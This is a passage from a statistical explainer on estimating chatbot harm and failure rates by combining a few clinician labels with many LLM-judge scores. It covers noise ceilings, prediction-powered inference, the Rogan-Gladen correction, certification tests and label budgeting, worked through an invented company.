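| The first clinician was in a hurry and went by tone | Takes more time | Yes, if haste was the cause |
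| Apologies sway clinicians in general | Reads a version without them | Yes, but so do real differences in tone |
| No clinician can see what the user did next | Nothing | No |

The judge would still score the original text in every row. Removing the apologies is risky because a warm tone may help someone in a crisis, in which case it is part of the answer's true safety. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends testing how sensitive ratings are to framing. The company could do this by having one group of clinicians rate the original answers and another group rate the reworded versions. If both the clinicians' and the judge's ratings changed, tone would be a common cause of both, and the company would have to decide from its rubric whether that counted as error.

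A bias shared by all experts is harder to detect. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 licensed clinicians to rate psychological advice and guess whether an AI or an expert had written it. The clinicians guessed no better than chance, but they rated the scientific quality of advice they attributed to an expert at 3.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.93 for advice they attributed to an AI. The study can't show whether believing that an expert wrote the advice raised its rating, or whether good advice led clinicians to guess that an expert wrote it. If the belief raised the ratings, any answer that sounded like an expert's would be rated too highly, and a second clinician would probably make the same mistake.

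Clinicians may also lack the information they need. Jafari and colleagues point out that raters see only isolated text, without the body language and history a clinician normally uses, and that an answer's consequences can take months or years to appear. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Two clinicians could therefore agree about an answer and both be wrong about its effects.

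### The noise ceiling

If a judge's errors are independent of the label's errors, its correlation with the label cannot exceed the square root of the label's reliability. This limit is called the noise ceiling, and a perfect judge would reach it. For one of the invented clinicians, the ceiling is √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so the judge's correlation of 0.42 is two-thirds of what a perfect judge would get.

Averaging several ratings raises reliability and therefore the ceiling. The earlier formula for the mean of *k* ratings, which Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, gives the mean of three clinicians' ratings a reliability of 3 × 0.4 / (1 + 2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.67. The ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.82. The last two columns show how strongly the invented judge and one further clinician would correlate with the average if all errors were independent.

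| Clinicians per answer | Reliability of their average | Noise ceiling | Judge with accuracy 0.66 | One further clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. Its correlation rises from 0.42 to 0.58 only because the reference improves, so correlations from studies with different numbers of raters are not directly comparable. The benefit of extra raters shrinks quickly, and a reliability of 0.9 would take 14 clinicians per answer. *SCRIBE* (2026), which collected human ratings of meaning, estimates that reaching 0.9 would take about 14 raters per item for ratings made out of context and 25 to 29 for ratings made in context.

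The Spearman-Brown formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one factor their agreement was below chance (−0.203), and the formula gives no meaningful result for a negative value. Averaging also cannot remove a bias that the raters share. If an apology influences the ratings of all five clinicians on a panel, their average will be more reliable than one clinician's rating but will still include the apology's effect.

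A judge that shares the clinicians' errors can exceed the ceiling because it predicts part of the noise in their labels. A correlation above the ceiling therefore suggests shared error or a bad estimate of reliability. Shared error can also be present when the correlation is below the ceiling. The hypothetical judge with an error correlation of +0.5 has a correlation of only 0.54 with one clinician, well under the ceiling of 0.63.

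Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling estimates accuracy, but the estimate can be very imprecise. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80 and corrected the observed correlations for noise in both measurements. The corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1. The company's estimate would be more precise than that. If two clinicians rated each of the 200 answers, the standard error of the judge's estimated accuracy would be roughly 0.08, so a true accuracy of 0.66 could easily come out as 0.55 or 0.77. Runcie and Cheng advise using the same heritability estimate for every model in a comparison, so that an error in it does not favour one of them.

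### When a judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other

Studies often validate a judge by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge's verdicts on rubric violations agreed with those of six annotators at 0.71 after correction for chance, and pairs of annotators agreed at 0.76. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) goes further and calls human agreement the practical ceiling for an automated scorer on subjective rubrics.

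A judge can agree with clinicians more closely than they agree with each other. Two of the invented clinicians correlate at 0.40 with each other, but a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at 0.63, because only the clinician's score would contain noise. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) proves that agreement between two raters generally understates the highest agreement a prediction can reach, and by more when the raters are noisier. In its simulation of 1,000 essays, the noisiest pair of raters agreed at 0.48, while perfect predictions agreed with the average of their scores at 0.80. Human agreement is an even easier standard to beat when the judge is compared with an average of people's scores but the people are compared with each other. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) found that its judge agreed with people better than they agreed among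 themselves, and gives this difference in comparison as the likely reason.

Matching human agreement is therefore an easy test to pass when human labels are noisy. The invented judge passes because its agreement with a person is 0.42, compared with 0.40 between two people, although its true correlation with harm is only 0.7. Even with unlimited reruns, its scores would leave 51% of the variance in true harm unexplained.

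*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect on real labels. Five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Over all items, people agreed with each other at 0.70 and a language model agreed with their majority at 0.72. On the 58% of items where all five people agreed, the model agreed with them at only 0.83. Human agreement on those items is 1.00 by selection, and a sixth person would probably have dissented now and then, so the gap overstates the model's disadvantage. But the model contradicted the unanimous panel on 11% of these items, which the overall figure doesn't show. The paper adds that when two people disagree, even a random label agrees with them at least as much as they agree with each other. It recommends reporting agreement separately for items where people agree and items where they don't.

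High overall agreement can also hide the errors that matter most for safety. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, four judges matched the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians matched each other, but missed 15 to 23% of the ratings in the most harmful category. The judges and clinicians also used the same rubric, so their agreement will not reveal a danger that the rubric leaves out.

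In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) defend comparing a model's agreement with humans to the humans' agreement with one another. The three, all doctoral students, classified texts from 14 political science studies and had 13 language models do the same. In the seven studies where the students agreed more, their average agreement was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the students agreed at 0.28 and those models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. The models also disagreed most with one another on the texts that divided the students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and instructions, and that a model's departure from a human label is not necessarily the model's error. In support of this, a clearer codebook for one study raised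 agreement among the students from about 0.27 to 0.64.

They treat similar agreement as one piece of evidence for validity, which is reasonable when the main worry is that models read texts differently from people. But similar agreement does not address bias that people and models share. In their analysis, a text counts as clear when the human coders agree on it, so one that misled every student and model in the same way would count as clear.

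## Estimating a failure rate from few expert labels and many judge scores

The example company may also want to know how harmful its 10,000 answers are on average, or what share of them are dangerous. Averaging the 200 clinician ratings gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The average of the 10,000 judge scores is precise, but it may be far from what clinicians would say. The company can get a better estimate than either by starting from the clinician average and using the judge scores only to correct for how the 200 answers happen to differ from the full 10,000.

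### A corrected average

The estimate is

mean rating in the sample − *b* × (judge's mean in the sample − judge's mean in the pool)

Suppose the clinicians' ratings average 3.2, while the judge's scores average 4.6 in the labelled sample and 4.4 in the pool. The answers in the sample therefore seem slightly more harmful than those in the pool. With a coefficient *b* of 0.5, the estimate is 3.2 − 0.5 × (4.6 − 4.4) = 3.1. The judge scores harm more than a point higher than the clinicians do, but this doesn't affect the estimate because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two averages. Statisticians call a measurement used this way a control variate.

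If the company picks the 200 answers at random, each with the same chance of selection, the expected sample mean of any measurement equals its pool mean. The expected gap between the judge's two means is therefore zero, and for any fixed *b* the correction averages to zero over repeated draws. The corrected estimate then has the same expected value as the mean rating, which is the average that clinicians would give the whole pool. This holds even if the judge overrates long answers or scores at random, but it requires random selection. If clinicians rated only answers that users had complained about, the correction would remove only the part of the resulting bias that the judge scores captured. Even with random selection, the estimate keeps any bias that the clinicians share.

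To see how much precision the judge adds, let *y* be a rating and *s* a judge score. The estimate equals *b* times the judge's pool mean, which the company knows exactly, plus the sample mean of *y* − *bs*. Sampling error therefore comes only from *y* − *bs*, whose variance is

var(*y*) − 2*b* cov(*y*, *s*) + *b*² var(*s*)

This is smallest when *b* = cov(*y*, *s*)/var(*s*), the slope of an ordinary regression of ratings on judge scores. At that slope the variance is (1 − *R*²)var(*y*), where *R* is the observed correlation between ratings and scores. With *n* labelled answers in a pool of *N*, the estimate of the pool's average has a variance of

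(1/*n* − 1/*N*)(1 − *R*²)var(*y*)

If the company also wants to know about answers the chatbot has yet to give, the pool is itself a sample, which adds var(*y*)/*N*. Writing *π* for the labelled share *n*/*N*, the total is var(*y*)/*n* × (1 − (1 − *π*)*R*²). The ratings alone would have a variance of var(*y*)/*n*, so the judge makes each label worth

gain = 1 / (1 − (1 − *π*)*R*²)

labels. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, derive the same formula. With several proxies, *R*² becomes the share of the variance in ratings that their best weighted sum explains.

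In practice the company has to estimate *b* from the same 200 answers, which introduces a small bias. Zhang and colleagues show that the resulting error is the error in *b* multiplied by the gap between the judge's two means. Both factors shrink as the sample grows, so their product soon becomes negligible compared with the ordinary sampling error.

### What 200 labels become worth

The invented company has labelled 2% of its pool, so *π* = 0.02. The table also gives the result for an unlimited pool and the lowest label reliability that allows each correlation if the judge's errors are independent of the clinicians'.

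| Observed correlation | 200 labels are worth | With an unlimited pool | Lowest possible label reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 242 | 243 | 0.18 |
| 0.7 | 385 | 392 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 970 | 1,053 | 0.81 |

The first row shows the invented judge. If true harm has a standard deviation of 2 points, this judge narrows the 95% margin of error on average harm from 0.44 to 0.40 points. Collecting 42 extra ratings would narrow it as much and cost about $170 at the price Weilnhammer and colleagues paid, so the judge saves the company very little. Using the judge to score millions more answers would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

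A better judge would help less than the table suggests. Noise in a single clinician's ratings limits a judge's correlation with them to 0.63, so even a perfect judge would make 200 labels only as informative as about 329 labels without a judge. Reaching a correlation of 0.9 would require averaging seven clinicians' ratings for each answer.

Shared error affects this estimate differently from single predictions. If the judge's random errors correlate at +0.5 with the clinicians', the observed correlation rises to 0.54 and the 200 labels give as much precision as about 280 would alone. The gain is real because the judge's score partly predicts whether a clinician's rating came out too high or too low, so the correction removes some of that noise from the average.

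### From survey sampling to LACE

Survey statisticians have long used this formula, which they call the regression estimator, and Zhang and colleagues trace it to textbooks by Cochran (1977) and by Särndal and colleagues (1992). In 2018, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied essentially the same method to machine-written text, using automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases a text shares with a reference. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) report in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the method made human labels only about 10% more efficient there. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 under the gain formula.

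Prediction-powered inference, introduced by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023, generalised the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients. For an average, its original form fixes *b* at 1, so the estimate is the judge's pool mean plus the average difference between label and judge score in the sample. This works well with an accurate judge, but with a weak one it can be less precise than using the labels alone. If the invented judge's scores varied as much as the ratings, setting *b* to 1 would make the estimate from 200 labels only as precise as one from about 170 labels without the judge, so the company would do better to ignore the judge.

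The tuned form, PPI++, followed later in 2023 and estimates *b* from the labelled sample. With enough labels, it does at least as well as the expert labels alone, since *b* falls to about zero when the judge is uninformative. Dorner and colleagues proved that for yes/no labels and verdicts, no unbiased estimator that uses the same random samples has a lower variance. Their proof covers methods that treat the judge as a black box and ignore the content of each answer.

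The local estimator LACE, which Zhang and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates a separate average for each group of items, such as each difficulty level. It combines several proxies and lets their coefficients vary by group, with a ridge penalty to keep the coefficients stable when a group has few labels. The invented company could use LACE to estimate average harm separately for answers about medication and answers about self-harm, relying more on the judge where its scores better predict the clinicians' labels.

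Zhang and colleagues tested LACE on eight question-answering benchmarks, including school mathematics and science, with 500 questions from each. They had correct answers for every question but gave the methods only 50, 100 or 200 of these labels. For each of the three models tested, the proxies were a judge's score, comparisons with three other models, the tested model's stated confidence, and how much the judge's scores varied between prompts. On average, LACE reduced squared error by a factor of 5.5 compared with using the revealed labels alone, while the best competing method reduced it by a factor of 2.6. LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels.

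The improvement depended on using both several proxies and local coefficients. With the judge's score as the only proxy, the local method improved on the labels alone by 5% on average, and did worse than them when there were 50 labels. With all the proxies but the same coefficients for every group, the improvement was a factor of 1.6.

The 5.5-fold reduction in squared error is equivalent to fewer than 5.5 times as many labels, because Zhang and colleagues measured error against the results for the same 500 questions, and 200 labels already cover 40% of those. By the finite-pool formula above, LACE's result with 200 labels corresponds to having about 390, and its result with 50 labels to having about 190. The test was also easier than safety rating. Each question had a known correct answer, so the labels contained little of the noise that limits a judge's value when clinicians disagree, and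 the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was far stronger than some of the models it assessed, such as Ministral 3B.

### Learning a curve from other tasks

A company with labels on earlier chatbots might use them to improve its judge scores for the new one. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, May 2026) shows when this can help. Its method learns how proxy scores relate to labels on every task except the target one (here, the new chatbot), and uses that relationship to convert the target task's proxy scores. It then applies the usual correction with the target task's own labels, so a conversion that fits the new task badly makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

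They prove that in large samples this beats tuned prediction-powered inference only if the relation between proxy and label is nonlinear, because the gain depends on the proxy only through its correlation with the label, and shifting or rescaling the scores doesn't change that correlation. If the earlier labels show only that the judge scores two points too high or uses half the scale, tuning on the new labels already corrects for that.

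If clinicians rate nearly all answers as harmless until the judge's score reaches 7, and as very harmful above that, a curve can predict their ratings better than a straight line. Learning the curve may take more than 200 labels, but researchers could fit it to expert labels of earlier chatbots' answers.

Emmenegger and colleagues tried this on language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US election. Human annotators rated how much a model's answer changed when the prompt described a different kind of user, and GPT-5 mini predicted those ratings. Learning the curve from other tasks narrowed the confidence intervals when labels were scarce. However, the paper's opening comparison was made without tuning *b*, so it does not show how much the curve adds to the tuned method.

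### Correcting by the judge's error rates

When both labels and verdicts are yes or no, there is another way to correct the judge. Suppose an invented judge flags 90% of dangerous answers (its detection rate) and 5% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). If 2% of the pool is dangerous, it will flag 0.90 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7% of the answers, more than three times the true failure rate. Rogan and Gladen solved this equation for the true rate in 1978, in work on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

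failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, as it should.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model judges. It estimates the two error rates from human labels and calculates a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those rates and in the share flagged. In the paper's simulations, intervals based on raw verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

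The correction is unattractive if it leaves more uncertainty than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive when this happens. If the judge is right with the same probability *q* on safe and dangerous answers, and both the sample and the pool are large, the correction beats the labels alone only when the failure rate lies within

½ ± √(½ − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²))

If the judge is right 90% of the time on both failures and non-failures (*q* = 0.9), the correction is more precise than using the expert labels alone only for failure rates between 17% and 83%. At *q* = 0.95, the range widens to between 6% and 94%. Below about 0.85, the correction doesn't help at any failure rate. For a failure rate of 2%, *q* would have to be above 0.98. Lee and colleagues measured the accuracy of seven judges against human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to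 help at any failure rate. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for it to help at some failure rates.

For a yes/no judge, the squared correlation in the gain formula is

*R*² = *J*² × *θ*(1 − *θ*) / (*f*(1 − *f*))

where *θ* is the failure rate, *f* the share flagged and *J* the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. This allows a direct comparison of the two corrections. The next table applies both to the invented judge, again with 200 random labels in a pool of 10,000.

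| True failure rate | Worth of 200 labels with a control variate | Worth of 200 labels with the Rogan-Gladen formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 689 | about 490 |
| 10% | 440 | about 240 |
| 2% | 257 | about 57 |

At a failure rate of 2%, the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a worse estimate than using the expert labels alone. With about 196 safe answers in the labelled sample, the standard error of the judge's false-alarm rate is 1.6 percentage points. The formula divides this by 0.85, giving an error of 1.8 points, almost as large as the failure rate itself. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the failure rate directly.

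As the judge gets weaker, the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate grows in proportion to 1/*J*², whereas tuned prediction-powered inference degrades more slowly (Fiedler 2026, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*).

The two methods also rest on different assumptions:

| | Prediction-powered inference | Rogan-Gladen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Where the labelled answers come from | A random sample of the pool | Possibly another set of answers, with a different failure rate |
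| What must be the same in both sets | Everything, on average, which random sampling ensures | The judge's two error rates |
| What happens with a useless judge | The tuned form falls back on the labels | The estimate becomes unstable |

The main reason to choose the Rogan-Gladen formula is its looser requirement on where the labels come from. In one simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the success rate in the test set at 50% and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled set. Their estimate stayed unbiased, while prediction-powered inference became biased. A company could therefore deliberately label many dangerous answers to measure the detection rate, or reuse old labels for a new chatbot. Reusing labels is risky because error rates can change between models, and Fiedler found a case in which reuse reversed the result of a comparison.

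A company with a random sample can model the judge's error rates without the loss of precision shown in the table. It can use maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, by finding the values that make all the labels and verdicts most probable. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, in large samples, this estimate of the failure rate has the same variance as tuned prediction-powered inference.

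Their own method also confines the judge's two rates to plausible ranges calculated from the labelled sample. They tested it on SafeRLHF, a public dataset of chatbot responses with human safety labels, by estimating how often the early open model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses. Its mean squared error was about 9% lower than that of the other leading methods. When they also analysed responses separately by the judge's confidence, the reduction exceeded 30% with few labels, equivalent to having over 40% more labels.

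The estimate may be biased, because the true rates may lie outside the ranges. If the company fixed the judge's rates at slightly wrong values, more data would not remove the bias. When failures are rare, the false-alarm rate matters most. At a failure rate of 2%, a small mistake in the assumed false-alarm rate causes 49 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the detection rate.

### When a judge can at most double the labels

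Dorner and colleagues proved that under one condition a judge can at most double the value of the labels. Their result concerns yes/no scores, such as safe or unsafe. The condition is

0.5 ≤ judge's agreement with the true scores ≤ evaluated model's true score

In a safety test, the model's true score is the share of its answers that are safe, and agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. When the condition holds, *R*² cannot exceed 0.5. An unbiased estimator that combines *n* random labels with the judge's verdicts can then be at most as precise as 2*n* random labels alone, however many verdicts the judge supplies.

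Dorner and colleagues had in mind new models that perform better than the models judging them. In safety testing, the condition is also easy to meet when nearly all answers are safe. If 98% of a chatbot's answers are safe, the bound applies to any judge that labels between 50% and 98% of all the answers correctly. That includes the invented judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which labels 94.9% correctly.

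An extreme case shows why the limit is so low. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, and a judge flags all of them along with 200 safe ones. It is right on 98% of the answers, but only half of its flags are correct. *R*² is 0.49, so 200 expert labels with the judge are as informative as about 385 without it. A judge can exceed the factor of two only if it makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot has failures. If the number of mistakes is *ε* times the number of failures, with *ε* below 1, the bound rises to 2/*ε*. A judge that was wrong on 0.5% of these answers would have *ε* = 0.25, so each expert label would be worth at most eight.

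High agreement does not guarantee any gain. If a judge flagged 1% of the answers at random, it would be right on 97% of all the answers, but its verdicts would give no information about which ones were dangerous. Dorner and colleagues prove that at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, a judge can add nothing.

In their experiments, yes/no verdicts gave gains below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped, but the gain stayed below two when the tested model was as good or nearly as good as the judge. Gains rarely exceeded 50% in the earlier studies of prediction-powered inference that they reviewed.

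The bound applies to labels drawn at random from the whole pool, but splitting the pool into groups and sampling within each can do somewhat better. The bound does not apply when judging is much easier than the task, or when the company can train a specialised judge that makes fewer mistakes than the chatbot. LACE's larger gains are consistent with the proof because LACE used a strong judge to assess weaker models, and several graded proxies instead of one yes/no verdict.

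### Few labels and rare failures

With very few labels, the company cannot estimate *b* or the remaining error well, and the corrected average can be less precise than the average of the labels alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 labels for each model or version being compared, and reports no corrected results below 15. Arawjo also advises against adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled answers, because the judge would then fit those answers unusually well and the correction would underestimate its errors on the unlabelled ones.

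A small sample can still reveal a large bias. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, which uses simulated scores, a student compares two versions of a feedback tool using a judge that favours long texts. The second version is better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback is shorter, so the judge scores it 0.08 points lower, despite an agreement of 0.83 with human ratings. Correcting the comparison with 15 labels per version gives the second version an estimated advantage of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

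From other simulations, Arawjo concludes that a judge is worth using if its *R*² is at least 0.4 and not worth using if it is below 0.2. At 0.4, each expert label combined with the judge's scores is worth about 1.5 labels alone. The company's original judge of average harm has an *R*² of 0.18 and would fail this test, but the ratings are so noisy that even a perfect judge would only just pass.

Rare failures make estimates unreliable even with a sample of 200. At a failure rate of 2%, the sample would contain about four dangerous answers, so the estimated detection rate would depend on a handful of cases. At a rate of 1%, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing none. In that case, every label would be "safe", and the tuned method would set *b* to zero and estimate a failure rate of zero with a margin of error of zero.

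The same false certainty arises when the judge agrees with the clinicians on every item in the sample, because there are no errors from which to estimate the judge's bias. As a stopgap, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up labelled items on which the judge errs in opposite directions, and disclosing them in the results. This widens the interval without shifting the estimated bias.

### Certifying that a failure rate is low

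A company may only need to show that a chatbot's failure rate is below some limit before releasing it. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a hypothesis test. They start by assuming that the failure rate is at or above the limit, and the company may reject that assumption only if it would make the data unlikely. This is meant to keep the chance of certifying an unsafe model to about 5%.

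The method converts the limit on the failure rate into a limit on the share of answers the judge flags. If the invented company's limit is 5%, a chatbot failing at exactly that rate would have 9.25% of its answers flagged by the judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the company knew those two judge rates exactly, it could certify the chatbot whenever the judge flagged less than about 8.8% of the pool. But it has to estimate them from the labelled sample, and allowing for that uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 6.5%. The judge flags 6.7%, so the chatbot narrowly misses certification, although its true failure rate is 2%.

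The clinicians' labels alone would probably have been enough to certify the chatbot. If they found four dangerous answers among the 200, the chatbot would pass a direct test, because a failure rate of 5% would produce four or fewer only 2.6% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which their test is more likely than a direct test to certify a safe model, and the judge in this invented example does not meet it.

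Feng and colleagues tested the method on SafeRLHF and on two collections of toxic or hateful online comments. It kept the false certification rate near the intended 5%. With accurate judges, it certified safe models considerably more often than human labels alone did, but prediction-powered inference usually did better, especially with poor judges. They accept the weaker performance because their method shows which kind of mistake the judge makes, and this helps a company choose a better judge. No practical method came close to the results they calculated for a judge whose error rates were known exactly.

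These tests used small, older models, and the certificates depend on the accuracy of the human labels. Feng and colleagues also warn that their calculations rely on normal approximations, which may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest exact binomial limits instead. For example, if the clinicians labeled none of the 200 answers dangerous, the exact limit from their labels alone would let the company say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.5%.

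## Deciding how many outputs experts should rate, and which

So far the invented company has had 200 clinician ratings and 10,000 judge scores. A company planning a study can choose both numbers, as well as which answers its clinicians read. The best choices depend on whether it wants an average, a verdict on every answer, or a test of the judge.

### The cheapest split for an average

Suppose the company wants to know the average harm of the answers its chatbot gives. With *n* expert labels, *N* judge scores and an observed correlation *ρ* between the two, the corrected average from the previous section has a variance of

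*σ*²[(1 − *ρ*²)/*n* + *ρ*²/*N*]

where *σ*² is the variance of the labels. The judge's scores explain a share *ρ*² of that variance, and the error in this part shrinks as the company buys more scores. Only more expert labels reduce the error in the rest.

Let a label cost *c*ₑ and a score *c*ⱼ. One more dollar spent on labels lowers the variance by *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/(*n*²*c*ₑ), and one more dollar spent on scores lowers it by *σ*²*ρ*²/(*N*²*c*ⱼ). If one of these were larger, the company could gain by moving money towards it. At the best split they are equal, which gives

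*n*/*N* = √[((1 − *ρ*²)/*ρ*²) × (*c*ⱼ/*c*ₑ)]

The table assumes $20 per label and $0.01 per score. The $20 is five times what Weilnhammer and colleagues paid because it allows for recruitment costs and scarcer specialists.

| Observed correlation | Outputs that experts should rate | Saving compared with labels alone, at equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1 in 21 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 44 | 47% |
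| 0.9 | 1 in 92 | 79% |

The formula does not depend on the budget, so a company with twice the money should buy twice as many scores and labels. If the formula calls for more scores than there are answers, the company should score every answer and spend the rest of the budget on labels.

At these prices, the split between expert labels and judge scores doesn't have to be exact. The invented company spent $4,100 and had clinicians rate 1 answer in 50. With its judge's correlation of 0.42, the best split of that money would have been about 203 labels and 4,200 scores, but that would have lowered the variance by less than 1%, because the extra scores cost only a cent each.

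A proxy saves money only when its correlation with the label exceeds 2√*κ*/(1 + *κ*), where *κ* is the price of a proxy score divided by the price of a label. More expensive proxies therefore need a stronger correlation. The threshold is about 0.04 for a one-cent judge, so almost any judge would save money, but it is 0.57 for a lay rating at $2.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive a similar rule for the original form of prediction-powered inference, which uses the judge's scores without adjusting them. Their rule replaces (1 − *ρ*²)*σ*² with the average squared difference between score and label. A judge that always scores two points too high therefore looks worse than its correlation suggests. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues recalibrated their judges' scores before using them. If the average squared difference is about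 as large as the variance of the labels, the rule is to have experts label everything.

### Starting from the precision required

A company may know how precise its answer must be before it knows its budget. Kim starts from the number of human ratings that a study without a judge would need, *n*\*, and looks for cheaper combinations that are just as precise. Judges score all the outputs in the first stage, and humans rate a sample of them in the second. Setting the two variances equal and solving for the number of human ratings gives

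*n* = (1 − *ρ*²) / (1/*n*\* − *ρ*²/*N*)

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human ratings without judge scores. Earlier data suggest that the judge's scores explain 70% of the variance in those ratings (a correlation of about 0.84). The study would then need only 65 human ratings with 2,000 judge scores, or 100 with 400. More judge scores cannot reduce the number of human ratings below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

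Kim does not give prices for the two kinds of rating. If an expert rating costs $20 and a judge's score costs $0.01, the design with 65 expert ratings costs $1,320, compared with $4,000 for 200 expert ratings without a judge. The cheapest equally precise design, with about 62 expert ratings and 4,200 scores, would save only about $40 more. The invented company's judge explains only 18% of the variance in clinicians' ratings, so matching the precision of 200 ratings without a judge would still take 166 ratings.

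The plan is vulnerable to error in *ρ*², which has to be estimated from a pilot study. If the estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, 65 ratings and 2,000 scores give only the precision of 126 ratings. Errors of this size are likely with small pilots. In a pilot of 30 answers, an observed value of 0.7 is compatible with true values from about 0.47 to 0.85. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value. At 0.47, the company would collect 111 ratings instead of 65, which is still far fewer than 200.

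Kim also assumes that human disagreement is noise around a well-defined quantity. The method cannot help if clinicians disagree because they hold different ideas of safety.

### More labels where the judge predicts badly

Judges rate some things more accurately than others. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. Where a judge nearly always matches the experts, another expert label adds little information. The company should therefore have experts label more of the kinds of answer that its judge gets wrong.

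We can work out how many more answers experts should rate by the same reasoning about the last dollar. If each answer of some kind has a probability *π* of going to an expert, and the judge's expected squared error on such answers is *u*, they add *u*/*π* to the variance and *π* to the cost. The best *π* is then proportional to √*u*, the typical size of the judge's error.

Suppose that half of the invented answers are about medication, where the judge is typically off by one point, and half are about self-harm, where it is typically off by three. Clinicians should rate 1% of the medication answers and 3% of the self-harm answers, or 50 and 150 answers. Compared with rating 100 of each, this lowers the variance due to the judge's errors by 20%.

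Kim's example has two groups of 500 outputs, and the judge explains 80% of the variance in one and 30% in the other. The design that matches 200 human ratings with the fewest ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in all. Sampling both groups at the same rate would take about 102, so unequal sampling reduces the number of ratings by 8%. Kim instead compares the 94 with an equally valid design that needs 195, which overstates the benefit because that design puts most of its ratings where the judge is already good. Across the cases Kim tried, unequal sampling reduced the number of ratings by at most 12.9%, and by barely 2% when the judge explained 60% of the variance in one group and 30% in the other.

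Angelopoulos and colleagues go further and give each output its own chance of going to the expensive rater. Outputs always go if the judge's expected error exceeds a threshold, and the rest go with a chance proportional to that error. Their main test estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to Claude 2.1's, but the "expensive" rater was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, voting ten times on each pair. The judge was a small model trained to predict those votes. To reach a typical error of 5 percentage points, their method needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have used.

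Much of that gain came simply from using a cheap rater. On this dataset and on one with human labels, choosing individually which outputs to send to the expensive rater was only slightly better than sending a fixed share at random, because the cheap rater's estimated uncertainty varied little from one output to the next. Calculations using the cheap rater's true errors showed that choosing individually could gain much more, so the obstacle is that cheap raters predict their own errors poorly. The gains were also smaller when Angelopoulos and colleagues learned the settings from 200 fully labelled examples instead of borrowing them from comparisons of other models.

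Unequal sampling requires a correction. An answer that had a 1% chance of selection must count for 100 answers in the estimate, and one that had a 3% chance for about 33. On average, the extra weight exactly makes up for the answers that weren't selected. This works only if the company sets and records the chances itself and none of them is zero. Very small chances are also a problem, because if an answer with a 0.1% chance is selected and the judge is five points off, that one answer moves the estimated average for the whole pool by half a point.

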